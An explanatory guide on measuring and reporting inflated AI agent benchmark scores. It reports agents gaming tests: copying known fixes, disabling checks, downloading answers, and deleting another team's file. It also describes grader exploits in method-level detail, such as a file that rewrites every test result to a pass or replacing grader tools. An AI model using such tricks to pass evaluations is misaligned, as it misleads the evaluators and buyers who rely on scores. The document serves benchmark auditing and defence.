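# How to report inflated AI benchmark scores beside a legitimate baseline

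## What is an inflated benchmark score, and what do auditors examine?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an automatic way of scoring them. Developers, buyers and governments use the scores to compare AI models and track progress. Many current benchmarks test agents, which are language models that work over many steps, use tools such as a command line or a web browser, and change files and systems as they go.

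A score is inflated when it includes passes that the agent did not earn. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, describe IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, a test of software repair. The model had produced roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying the known fixes from the projects' version history. A report on a case like this needs both the inflated score and the legitimate baseline, which is an estimate of the score from passes the agent did earn. The baseline is much harder to obtain than the inflated score.

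### From task to score

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes the parts of an agent benchmark. A task is a single test with defined inputs and a criterion for success. In SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench, each task is a real bug report from an open-source Python project, and the agent has to repair the code. The agent reads the report, searches the code, edits files, tries things out and then stops. The transcript is the full record of its messages and actions on the task. The harness is the software that gives the agent its tasks, tools and limits and collects its output for grading. Anthropic's engineers split it into an evaluation harness, which runs the test, and an agent harness, which lets the model act.

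The grader is the program, test suite or model that determines whether the agent passed. On SWE-bench Verified, the grader runs the project's tests, and the agent passes if the tests that used to fail now succeed and none of the others break. The benchmark score is the share of tasks passed. Agents behave differently from one run to the next, so careful evaluators run the agent several times on each task.

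Graders of this sort check the state of the environment after the agent has finished. If a flight-booking agent writes that it has booked a flight and the airline's database holds no reservation, a grader that checks the database will catch the false claim. But the check doesn't show how a reservation got there, so someone has to read the transcript to find out.

### What counts as cheating

The grader checks something different from what the evaluator wants, though usually close to it. In a simple example from CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the evaluator wants the agent to fix a bug, while the grader checks that the tests pass. OpenAI's o4-mini once had to repair code in which an internal check failed under certain conditions. The bug report suggested a way to remove the cause, but the model switched off the check instead, and the tests passed.

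Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting the score without doing the task the score should measure. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the training method in which a model earns rewards for good results. *Background*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, recounts that developers had to design training tasks carefully so that models did not settle on unintended solutions with a high reward. Evaluators now have the same problem with their tests.

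CAISI's definition is somewhat broader. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman say a model cheats when it exploits a mismatch between the skill the evaluator means to measure and the task as it actually runs, and so solves the task in a way that makes the measurement invalid. They divide the cases into two groups. In solution contamination, the agent obtains information that improperly reveals the answer, such as a walkthrough on the internet. In grader gaming, it submits work that satisfies the scoring system without accomplishing the task, as o4-mini did.

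An agent can meet this definition without breaking a rule. CAISI had allowed agents on SWE-bench Verified to use the internet so that they could install software, and OpenAI's o3 used that access to read later versions of the code it was supposed to fix. CAISI treats whether o3 understood that this was out of bounds as a separate question. The evaluator wanted to know if the model could repair the code, and a copied repair does not show that. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) bases its definition on the rules instead. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *frontier model evaluations show they cheat* (2026) quotes that definition, which covers actions that are "out of scope for the task or explicitly disallowed by the rules" and that the agent takes as a shortcut to its goal. The two definitions will agree on most cases but can differ when an agent uses a permission the evaluator gave it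 by mistake, so an auditor who counts cheating has to say which definition the count follows.

Not every unearned pass involves cheating. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), an audit of runs on five benchmarks, counts a pass as reward hacking only when the transcript contains direct evidence of a concrete mechanism, of the agent's intent (unless the act is deceptive in itself) and of a bearing on the grade. Unearned passes without that evidence raise the score just as much. Graders also fail some runs that deserve to pass. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task as written because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result.

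### Two kinds of audit

People who investigate inflated scores do one of two quite different things, and reports of their findings often run them together.

A benchmark auditor examines the test, looking for flaws in its harness and grader, and builds an exploit, which is a working method of passing tasks by abusing a flaw. The auditor then runs the exploit through the benchmark's normal procedure and records the score. The score that an exploit receives while solving nothing is a hacked score. It shows what the grader allows, even if no model under evaluation has used such an exploit. Wang and colleagues automated this work with a tool called BenchJack, which produced exploits for all ten benchmarks they tried. For them, the main advantage of an audit is that it can be finished before any model takes the test, whereas reading transcripts can reveal a hack only after it has happened.

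A run audit examines transcripts of what models did, often thousands of them, which is too many for people to read. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes the usual solution, in which language models score each transcript against a rubric. The rubric lists the known ways of cheating on that benchmark, gives examples of what to include and exclude, and has a category for anything else. At CAISI, people then checked every case of successful cheating that the tool had found. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges in which the agent must recover a secret string, 0.3% of the logs contained a success due to cheating. On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, where the agent must attack a server through one particular vulnerability, the figure was 4.8%, because several models had overwhelmed the server instead. CAISI presents these percentages as lower bounds.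 Failed attempts to cheat were far more common. Every model tried to guess a Cybench answer at least once, but none guessed correctly.

The two methods can give very different numbers for the same test. Wang and colleagues show an exploit that passes almost every task in SWE-bench, while CAISI read real runs on SWE-bench Verified and found successful cheating in about 0.3% of them. Both findings can be right, because the exploit was available but the 2025 models whose logs CAISI reviewed had mostly not used it. Later models might, so a low figure from a run audit can soon go out of date, while a flaw in a grader remains until someone repairs it.

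Each audit therefore needs its own baseline. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks. An auditor's exploit passes 95 of them. Separately, a model passes 60, and its transcripts show cheating in 12 of those. The exploit solves no tasks honestly, by construction, so a useful figure to report beside its 95 has to come from real agents that worked honestly on the same tasks. The difference between the two scores is the room for inflation. For the model's 60, the baseline must describe the same model on the same tasks. The first candidate is 48, the number of tasks it passed without cheating, though it might have solved some of the other 12 if it had tried. Printing this 48 beside the exploit's 95 would be a mistake, since the model never scored 95.

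### Why a buyer or a risk assessor should care

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 Cybench challenges, with web search and, at first, no instruction to avoid cheating. Models cheated in 37.1% of the passes. CAISI's figure for the same benchmark is a share of all logs, passed or failed. Calculated that way, the 78 cheated passes are about 15% of 506 attempts, which is roughly fifty times CAISI's rate, rather than the hundred times that a direct comparison with 37.1% would suggest. The paper's wider definition of cheating accounts for part of the difference, and newer models and ready-made search tools probably do too.

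Three of the models, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each passed 19 of the 23 challenges. Their solve rates, which count only passes with no sign of cheating, were 8, 11 and 15 out of 23 respectively, putting GPT-5.5 well ahead. When Kouremetis and colleagues repeated the test with an instruction to solve the challenges legitimately, Claude Opus 4.8 had 20 clean passes and GPT-5.5 had 17. With 23 tasks and one run per condition, a gap of three tasks is weak evidence that either model is better. Opus 4.8's rise from 8 clean passes to 20 is good evidence that it could do much more than its first solve rate suggested, and that excluding cheated passes can mislead a buyer as badly as counting them.

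Loopholes also raise a question of fairness. NIST points out that they in effect penalise models that follow the intent of the instructions, since those models miss passes that their rivals get by exploiting the loopholes.

For a risk assessor, an inflated score would exaggerate the danger a model poses. Cybench scores inform decisions about whether a model is too capable at hacking to release, and a model that downloaded the answers has not demonstrated that capability. But the cheating is itself a reason for concern. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* notes that a model that reaches its goal by unauthorised means can spoil a test, and that the same conduct in real use may cause harm. Only a run audit can provide evidence of such conduct. A hacked score from a benchmark audit is evidence about the grader, not about any model's character.

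### How common cheating is now

The most recent broad comparison is the reward hacking benchmark in *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI safety firm Gray Swan launched on December 1, 2026. The benchmark covers 20 models. Each model's rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios belong to 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a rate of 0.8%, and two of Google's newer models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, have rates of 8.0% and 18.6%. Faisal also reports much higher rates of 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

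The seven lowest rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Small differences among them mean little. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, has a rate of 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. But an error of that size could not plausibly close the gap to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Some developers have evidently reduced cheating much more than others.

Gray Swan built its scenarios to tempt agents, so these rates don't measure how often scores are inflated on ordinary benchmarks. An agent can finish honestly or by crossing a line, and some of the lines have little to do with scores. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent told to free space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. A model's rate also depends on the mix of scenarios, because some are much more tempting than others. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows this for Beam,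 another model that took Gray Swan's test. Beam stayed within its authorised scope in all five runs of a hacking exercise that it could solve that way. When it could finish only by leaving the scope, it did so in four of five runs.

A second test of this type, *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), supports this. *CheatBench* gave agents hard tasks along with an opportunity to cheat. One task was to work out from visual clues where a photograph was taken, in a workspace where a file held the coordinates. Overall cheating rates for nine agents ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. Phan and colleagues warn that a low rate shows only that an agent passed up the opportunities they planted, not that it doesn't cheat in general.

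A high overall cheating rate doesn't reliably predict the rate on a particular kind of task either. GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, had an overall rate of 72% on CheatBench and 100% in four of the ten categories. In the category closest to an ordinary coding benchmark, where the task was to repair software and the reference fix was in the version history, its rate was zero. Kimi K3, with a nearly identical overall rate of 70%, looked for the fix in 53% of those tasks.

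## What does a near-perfect score from an exploit prove?

In April 2026 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, led by the doctoral student Hao Wang, published a blog post about eight agent benchmarks. According to *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026), the group's exploit agent scored 100% on six of them without solving a single task. The agent scored about 98% on GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, in which agents operate a desktop computer. These figures come from a chart caption, but the article's text counts five benchmarks at 100% and a sixth at roughly 100%.

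The BenchJack paper followed in May and covered ten benchmarks. Wang and colleagues report 219 flaws and near-perfect hacked scores on nine of the ten. The table gives the hack rates from the paper's appendix and the kind of exploit that produced each.

| Benchmark | Subject | Kind of exploit | Tasks passed | Hack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | Changed test results to passes | 500 of 500 | 100% |
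| SWE-bench Pro | Software repair | Replaced the program that reads test results | 731 of 731 | 100% |
| FrontierSWE | Long software projects | Wrote the reward file itself | 17 of 17 | 100% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | Replaced a tool the grader relies on | 241 of 241 | 100% |
| OSWorld | Desktop computing | Fed the grader false data from the agent's machine | 369 of 369 | 100% |
| WebArena | Web navigation | Opened the files that hold the answers | 812 of 812 | 100% |
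| NetArena | Network management | Altered the grader while it was running | 5,000 of 5,030 | 99% |
| MLE-bench | Machine learning | Rebuilt the hidden answers from public data | 74 of 75 | 99% |
| SkillsBench | Coding skills | Replaced the test tools | 79 of 88 | 90% |
| AgentBench | Mixed agent tasks | Got the grader to run an answer as code | 300 of 903 | 33% |

AgentBench is the exception because it combines five types of task, and the exploit passed all 300 database tasks but none of the others. The nine misses on SkillsBench came from software images that failed to load, so they don't show that the grader blocked the exploit. For Terminal-Bench, the paper's overview lists 89 tasks, but its appendix reports 241 passes out of 241. An auditor has to name the version of the benchmark so that readers can tell which grader the score applies to.

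The hack rate on OSWorld rose from 73% in April to 100% in May, most likely because of a better exploit. A hack rate is best read as a minimum, because it is what one auditor achieved with one exploit, and the next auditor may get a higher score from the same flaws.

### How BenchJack builds an exploit

BenchJack directs a coding agent (Claude Code, for the published results) through three main stages.

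During reconnaissance, the agent sets up the benchmark and reads its code. It finds the official evaluation command, the scoring functions, the task definitions and the environment where a tested model will work. It then marks every place where something the tested model controls, such as a file or a final answer, reaches the grader. It also lists all the tasks so that it can tie later findings to specific ones.

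In the flaw scan, the agent checks the code for eight known classes of flaw. Conventional code scanners help with simple patterns but tend to miss logic errors. Each finding goes into a ledger with its location, the tasks it affects and a severity level. The agent has to mark each finding as unverified, because at this point it is only a suspicion.

During exploit construction, the agent writes a script that runs the benchmark from start to finish. If the benchmark has a working agent harness, the script keeps it but replaces the language model with a stand-in that returns prepared responses, which the harness carries out as it would a real model's. A second pass checks the script against a set of rules, and the agent revises it to hack as many tasks as it can. On SWE-bench Verified, the resulting exploit submits a small file that the testing software loads automatically and that changes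 every test result to a pass.

Wang and colleagues chose a score as the target because scores are easier to verify than findings. A suspicious line of code may turn out to be harmless, but a score of 500 out of 500 tasks is hard to dispute if the script followed the rules.

### What makes an exploit a fair test

Anyone who can edit a grader can get any score, so BenchJack's rules are meant to exclude that. An exploit must run the benchmark with the evaluation command given in the official documentation and an ordinary agent harness. It may not change the benchmark's files before the run. During the run, it may only use information a model could observe and take actions a model could take. The instructions also forbid using memorised answers or downloaded files, or relying on a mistake by the person running the evaluation.

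These rules separate what a model can do from what a submitter can do. Terminal-Bench's maintainers make the same distinction in an announcement about their leaderboard. They call it reward hacking when a model uses a loophole, and cheating when the submitter alters the benchmark or gives the agent information about specific tasks. One company had stored encrypted solutions inside its agent, and another had uploaded the test files with its agent, which it said was an accident. Both entries were removed from the leaderboard. Such cases show that submitters need watching, but they reveal little about whether a model working inside the test could fool the grader.

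Two of BenchJack's own exploits may break the rules. Some WebArena tasks use a language model as a judge, and the stand-in model answered the judge's calls as well as the agent's. An agent under test can't normally answer the judge's calls. Wang and colleagues describe another way an agent's answer might sway the judge, so those tasks may well be hackable, but the score of 812 out of 812 doesn't show that. The MLE-bench exploit downloads public data and reconstructs the hidden answers from it. The benchmark allowed internet access, so a model under test could do the same. However, BenchJack's instructions forbid downloading files to cheat, and the result doesn't apply to runs without internet access.

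### From the exploit to a conclusion

An auditor with a working exploit can argue as follows:

1. The benchmark's official procedure awarded the exploit a certain score.
2. The exploit did none of the work that the tasks call for.
3. A model taking the test could have seen the same information and taken the same actions.
4. So a model could receive that score without doing the work, and the score alone can't show that it did.

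Rerunning the script shows whether the procedure awards the score. The exploit's design usually makes it clear that it doesn't do the work. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, it submits the same file for all 500 tasks, whatever the bug. The most disputable premise is that a model could have done the same, as WebArena and MLE-bench show. If all three premises hold, the conclusion follows. It also applies to scores below the maximum, because an agent can use an exploit on some tasks and solve others honestly.

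A near-perfect score from an exploit doesn't show that published scores are inflated. The flaw inflated a published score only if that run used the same version of the grader with the same permissions, and the model used the flaw on enough tasks to matter. Wang and colleagues concede in their appendix that they don't show frontier models using these exploits in normal evaluations, and that some of the exploits might be hard for models to create.

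In *How We Broke Top AI Agent Benchmarks*, a Hacker News discussion of the April post, a commenter showed why the grader's version can matter. FieldWorkArena, a benchmark of field-work tasks, had a scoring function that checked whether the agent had replied but not what it said. The commenter pointed out that if the leaderboard used this function, almost every entry would score close to 100%, and they didn't. The Berkeley group may have found a bug in code that nobody runs. This is a good argument, but it applies only to flaws that honest agents would trigger by accident. An honest agent on SWE-bench Verified has no reason to submit a file that rewrites test results, so ordinary-looking scores there don't show that the flaw is absent.

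Evidence about published scores has to come from published runs. SWE-bench (2025) compared the submissions on its Verified and Lite leaderboards with the reference fixes. In one Verified entry, 78.7% of the fixes matched the reference exactly. The other Verified entries averaged 6.7%, or about 34 tasks in 500, and none exceeded 13%. A few exact matches are expected, since some bugs have only one obvious repair, but 78.7% is very hard to explain that way. This check looks for copied answers and would miss tampering with the tests, though the same submissions could be searched for that too.

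### How often would a model find the flaw unaided?

BenchJack can read the grader's code, an advantage that a model under test normally lacks. The rules restrict only what an exploit may use while it runs, so the auditor may read anything while designing it.

Access to the grader's code can make a large difference to whether a model finds an exploit. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) describe an exploit on KernelBench, which tests whether models can write fast code for graphics processors. The benchmark reports speed relative to a reference program. A model with access to the grader's code slowed the reference down, which made its own program appear almost 94,000 times faster. The exploit did not strictly require access to the code, but none of 49 attempts without access found it.

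The best figures on this question come from Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*. They gave three models the same 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, with instructions either to do the task normally or to pass without doing it. In the second case, the models received either no help, a description of publicly known exploits, or the grader's code. The percentages are shares of attempts.

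| Model | Passes with ordinary instructions | Hacks without help | Hacks with known exploits described | Hacks with the grader's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5% | 43.5% | 88.2% | 82.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.7% | 23.2% | 23.2% | 83.3% |

All three models succeeded in more than 80% of attempts when they had the grader's code, compared with 23% to 70% without help. The gap was about 29 percentage points for Claude Opus 5, 39 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A hacked score from an auditor who has read the code therefore overstates what a model would manage alone, though the gap will probably narrow as models get stronger.

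In a wider audit, Zeng and colleagues told three frontier models to hack 1,860 tasks from five command-line benchmarks without seeing the grader's code. The models succeeded on 409 tasks, or 22%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0 they succeeded on 47 of 89 tasks, whereas Zhong and colleagues had counted only 13 of the same 89 in June. Both papers report the same total of 3,632 successful hack transcripts, so the counts may differ because the researchers assigned overlapping tasks to benchmarks differently, not because of new attacks. Both counts are far below the 100% that BenchJack achieved on Terminal-Bench when it could read the grader's code.

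All of these attackers were instructed to cheat. Without such instructions, models' exploit rates vary widely. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), a test of agents with tools, found rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, all 2025 models. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software projects, 13.8% of 1,300 runs contained at least one action that looked like an exploit. In 132 runs, the agent submitted work with a clear bypass of the grader. The benchmark's defences caught all of these, so a count of attempts would have made the benchmark look compromised even though none of the bypasses the auditors identified had earned a point.

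Auditors should record instructed attacks separately from ordinary runs. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, the audit of leaderboard runs excludes trials in which agents were instructed to attack. Mixing the two could lead readers to mistake the auditor's attacks for the models' own conduct.

### Replies from critics and maintainers

The audits were useful because they showed which graders had failed, on how many tasks and through which flaw. This gave buyers more than a suspicion that a grader was weak in principle, and it gave maintainers something specific to repair. The audits did not show whether agents falsify their scores without a researcher's help, which another commenter on Hacker News considered the interesting question. The commenter doubted that the Berkeley result was very new, because an agent that controls the computer on which its score is recorded can obviously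 falsify the score, and benchmark scores have always depended on trust, since a developer can train a model on the test data.

Another objection in the same discussion is that published descriptions of exploits may end up in the training data of later models, which could then use them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a related risk, that people could use BenchJack to hack public leaderboards. The results with known exploits support the objection for at least some models. A description doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate but made no difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro's. A finding that models rarely discover an exploit unaided may therefore not hold for long once the exploit is public.

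Maintainers have changed their procedures, though the announcements from Terminal-Bench and Harbor don't mention the Berkeley audits. Terminal-Bench now requires transcripts for every passing run on its 2.0 leaderboard and has an AI judge examine them. This provides some of the evidence about published scores that an exploit can't. The maintainers had already found an agent that repeatedly downloaded solutions from the internet. According to Zeng and colleagues, the official Terminal-Bench repository has also adopted an earlier version of their method for finding exploits.

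Harbor (2026), the software framework that runs Terminal-Bench, added an option in May to grade work in a separate environment from the agent's. Only specified files pass between the two. Zeng and colleagues tested a similar separation on their 102 tasks. Claude Opus 5's success rate with known exploits fell from 95.4% to 18.3%, but when it had the grader's code, its success rate fell only from 99.3% to 96.1%. Separation therefore blocks most known exploits but leaves many others open to an attacker who knows what the grader checks.

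A hacked score from before such a repair is not evidence about the repaired grader until someone reruns the exploit. Under Terminal-Bench's numbering scheme for version 4.0, for example, removing a reward hack is a change that requires regrading.

### What to put beside the hacked score

By itself, a hacked score of 100% doesn't show how many points the benchmark awards for doing nothing or how well a real model does. Two baselines provide these figures, one for each.

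The null agent does nothing, and its score is the floor. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports this test on τ-bench, in which agents handle customer requests under a company's rules. Some requests are impossible by design, such as changing a ticket that allows no changes. The correct response is to leave the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing can pass. The null agent passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o, a capable model at the time, passed 35%.

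Zhu and colleagues found that the null agent passed 6% of the retail tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that an entirely empty run passed 5 of 115, or about 4%. The difference may come from what each test counted as doing nothing, which is a reason to describe the null agent exactly. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark of tasks across several online services, specifies that its null agent sends one fixed, uninformative reply, uses no tools and stops. That agent passed none of 397 tasks, so a floor of zero is evidently achievable.

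The floor affects how to interpret a hacked score. Zhu and colleagues also describe an exploit on τ-bench that copies the whole database into the answer. It passes a further 2% of the airline tasks, for a total of 40%. A reader who didn't know that the null agent scores 38% would credit the exploit with nearly all of that total. The FieldWorkArena exploit from April was close to being a null agent itself, since an empty reply was enough. The SWE-bench Verified exploit, by contrast, requires deliberate tampering, and a null agent that leaves the code unrepaired should score near zero. Two hacked scores near 100% can therefore come from different failures. Tampering corrupts only the scores of agents that do it, but a grader that passes empty replies also corrupts the scores of honest agents.

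The other baseline is the score a named model gets in the same harness without exploits, which shows how much an exploit could inflate that score. If the best legitimate score is 95%, an exploit could raise it by at most five points, although it could raise a much weaker model's score by far more.

The exploit and the honest baseline have to run in the same harness because the harness affects the score. τ-bench comes with four ways of connecting a model to its tools, and *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* found differences between them that users might not notice. One ends the task when the model makes a formatting error in a tool call, while another tolerates the same error. An honest score from the more tolerant version shouldn't be reported beside an exploit score from the strict one. The tasks, benchmark version and time limits should match too.

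The figures from Zeng and colleagues come closest to this kind of comparison because they give ordinary and hacked results for named models on the same tasks. They have two weaknesses as a baseline. The researchers chose tasks that a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, had solved, so pass rates of 81% to 93% are higher than the full benchmark would give. They also counted ordinary passes by the grader's reward alone, without checking those runs for cheating, so the solve rates could be lower than the pass rates.

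BenchJack is inconsistent about baselines. The version that auditors can load into their own coding agent includes instructions to report the final hacked score and "what a legitimate baseline score would be". This wording allows an estimate, though a measurement would be better. The report prompt of the automated pipeline, which produced the paper's results, includes no request for a baseline. Accordingly, the paper's appendix gives a hack rate for each of the ten benchmarks but no score for an honest model or a null agent, even though running a null agent on every task is on the paper's checklist for benchmark designers.

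The paper's closest thing to a floor comes from OSWorld, where some tasks are impossible. An agent that declares every task impossible passes 30 of 369, or about 8%. The exploit passed all 369, so most of its score depended on fabricating results rather than on the impossible tasks. Only a run by a real model would show how far the exploit's score exceeds that of honest work.

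## What does "the legitimately earned score" mean?

Even a real model may cheat on some of the tasks, so its raw score isn't necessarily an honest baseline. An auditor can discard the cheated passes and count the rest, or rerun the model with the shortcut closed or forbidden. For Claude Opus 4.8 on Cybench, the first method gives 35% and the second gives 87%. Either figure could fairly be called the legitimate score, so the auditor has to say which one they mean.

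### The measures and their formulas

Kouremetis and colleagues classify each attempt by whether the agent passed and whether it tried to cheat. Let N be the number of tasks, S the number of clean passes, C the number of cheated passes, and F the number of failed attempts that involved cheating. The usual measures follow from these four counts:

- pass rate = (S + C) / N
- solve rate = S / N
- cheat propensity = (C + F) / N
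- gap in points = pass rate − solve rate = C / N
- inflation multiplier = pass rate / solve rate = (S + C) / S

The gap and the multiplier both describe inflation, but they can rank models differently. Claude Opus 4.8 had the widest gap in the study, at 48 points, and a multiplier of 2.4. GPT-5.4 had the largest multiplier, at 5, but a gap of only 35 points. Cheat propensity measures conduct more than inflation, since it includes attempts that gained nothing. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to cheat on 12 of 23 tasks but passed only one of them by cheating.

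### What a warning changed

The 23 Cybench challenges in the study come from three public hacking competitions, and 13 of them are about cryptography. Kouremetis and colleagues chose challenges of medium difficulty, which strong models can solve, but not easily. Every agent had a command line, Python and web search, and was limited to 30 minutes or 1,000 steps per challenge.

Each of the 22 models attempted each challenge once under three conditions. In the first, the instructions did not mention cheating. In the second, a standard instruction told the model to solve the challenge legitimately, without reading the answer from the surrounding files or searching for it online. In the third, a severe instruction warned that cheating would mean automatic failure and listed the prohibited actions. An AI judge, a pattern-matching program and human reviewers then labelled the attempts. The researchers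 left out Grok 4.20's run under the standard instruction because the model had ended 18 of the 23 challenges within six messages.

| Instruction | Attempts | Clean passes | Cheated passes | Pass rate | Solve rate | Cheat propensity | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 506 | 132 | 78 | 41.5% | 26.1% | 33.0% | 1.6 |
| Standard | 483 | 174 | 30 | 42.2% | 36.0% | 18.6% | 1.2 |
| Severe | 506 | 174 | 11 | 36.6% | 34.4% | 8.5% | 1.1 |

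The first two rows cover slightly different sets of models. With Grok 4.20 excluded from both, the remaining 21 models passed 205 tasks with no instruction and 204 with the standard one. Cheated passes fell from 75 to 30, while clean passes rose from 130 to 174. Because the total barely changed, these results suggest that the models had often cheated on tasks they could have solved without cheating.

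That was not true of every task. In the first condition, five challenges accounted for 40 of the 78 cheated passes and had no clean ones. On two of the five, no model passed cleanly under any instruction. On another, a web challenge called frog-waf, three models passed cleanly with the standard instruction and five with the severe one. A cheated pass therefore doesn't show whether the model could have passed cleanly.

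### Earned and attainable scores

Without a warning, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks, a pass rate of 83%. Only eight of those passes were clean, so its earned score, the share of tasks it passed honestly in that run, is 35%. With the standard instruction, it had 20 clean passes, or 87%. This is an estimate of its attainable score, meaning what it can get when it has to work honestly.

A leaderboard maintainer deciding how much of the first run deserves credit needs the earned score. A buyer or risk assessor who wants to know whether the model can do the work needs the attainable score. In a shorter version of their paper, Kouremetis and colleagues call the solve rate "the honest capability measure". That is misleading for the unwarned run, because the standard instruction gave Opus 4.8 no help with the challenges and changed only how often it chose to do the work.

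Nobody could have worked out the 87% figure from the first run, however carefully they read it. Opus 4.8 had tried to cheat on all 15 challenges that it did not pass cleanly, including the four it failed, so the run contains no honest result for any of them. The transcripts give only some hints about whether a model could have solved a challenge without cheating. In one, Opus 4.8 spent about 37 messages taking a program apart, recognised which competition the challenge came from and downloaded the published solution. It might have succeeded with more work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 spent more than 200 messages on legitimate attempts at another challenge before it searched for the answer, and Kouremetis and colleagues conclude that it could not have solved that one alone.

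If we ignore luck, an unwarned run does limit the attainable score. The model can solve at least the S tasks it passed cleanly, and it can't solve the tasks it failed without cheating. The attainable number of passes is therefore between S and S + C + F. The table shows this range for five models, along with the number of clean passes each later achieved.

| Model | Passes with no instruction | Multiplier | Possible honest passes | Clean passes, standard instruction | Clean passes, severe instruction |
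|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 (8 clean) | 2.4 | 8 to 23 | 20 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 (2 clean) | 5.0 | 2 to 15 | 9 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 (3 clean) | 3.0 | 3 to 16 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 (15 clean) | 1.3 | 15 to 20 | 17 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 (10 clean) | 1.4 | 10 to 14 | 9 | 11 |

The two kinds of baseline nearly agree for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so an auditor could have used the earned score for either purpose. For the first three models, the range is so wide that only a rerun could narrow it. An auditor can use cheat propensity to determine in advance which case applies, because the width of the range is the cheat propensity multiplied by the number of tasks.

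The attainable score also depends on how the evaluator discourages cheating. Opus 4.8 had 20 clean passes (87%) with the standard instruction but 14 (61%) with the severe one. This may be because the severe instruction prohibits reading the file that contains the answer, although an honest attack on a server often ends with reading that file. A cautious model might therefore have held back from permitted actions. A report of "87% attainable" is incomplete without the instruction that was used.

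### Single runs and small counts

Each model attempted each challenge only once per condition, so some of these differences are luck. Kouremetis and colleagues looked at cases where a model hadn't cheated on a challenge in either of two conditions, and found that the result still changed 18.9% of the time, or on about four challenges in 23. They advise against reading anything into a difference of four or fewer. This limit is cautious, because some changes will cancel out. Opus 4.8's rise with the standard instruction and its smaller fall with the severe one both exceed the limit, but GPT-5.5's rise of two does not.

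The multiplier is especially fragile because the number of clean passes is its denominator. GPT-5.4 had ten passes, two of them clean, so its multiplier is 5. If reviewers had judged one more pass clean, the multiplier would have been 3.3, and with one fewer it would have been 10. The same change would move Opus 4.8's multiplier only to 2.1 or 2.7. A model with cheated passes and no clean ones has no multiplier. Printing the raw counts beside the ratio, as in "5 times (10 passes, 2 clean)", lets readers see the problem.

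### Two cases from software repair

IQuest-Coder-V1's claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified corresponds to 407 of the 500 tasks. The model had copied a quarter of those correct answers. Removing them leaves about 305, for an earned score of roughly 61%.

The corrected score is much higher than that. According to aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1* (2026), a technical review, the developer IQuestLab ran the model again in the official SWE-bench environment and replaced 81.4% with 76.2%, or 381 tasks. The lab's own *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also gives 76.2%. If the model's other results stayed about the same, it solved around three quarters of the tasks whose answers it had previously copied.

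Yang and colleagues list several versions of the model. The version with a "loop" design scored 76.2%, while the ordinary instruction-following version of the same size scored 70.4%. Comparing the original 81.4% with 70.4% instead of 76.2% would more than double the apparent inflation.

*Hodoscope* (2026), which presents a tool for finding unusual behaviour in transcripts, traces the accidental leak to outdated images of the test environment that still contained the later fixes. The cluster of history lookups that the tool picked out made up only 2.0% of all actions but had a large effect on the score. Outsiders were able to discover the copying because IQuestLab had published its transcripts. In a Hacker News thread about the case, a SWE-bench developer replied that the benchmark had already fixed the problem and that evaluators should use the current images.

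Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, found a larger discrepancy. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes the company's audit of 731 transcripts from Claude Opus 4.8, run at its maximum effort setting on SWE-bench Pro. The AI auditor was not shown which runs had passed. The model scored 87.1%, but 63% of its passes relied on retrieving the known fix, usually from the public web. When Cursor removed the version history, blocked almost all internet access and reran the test, the score fell to 73.0%.

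| Model and benchmark | Original score | Earned score | Attainable score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, Cybench subset | 83% | 35% | 87% (standard instruction) |
| IQuest-Coder-V1, SWE-bench Verified | 81.4% | about 61% | 76.2% |
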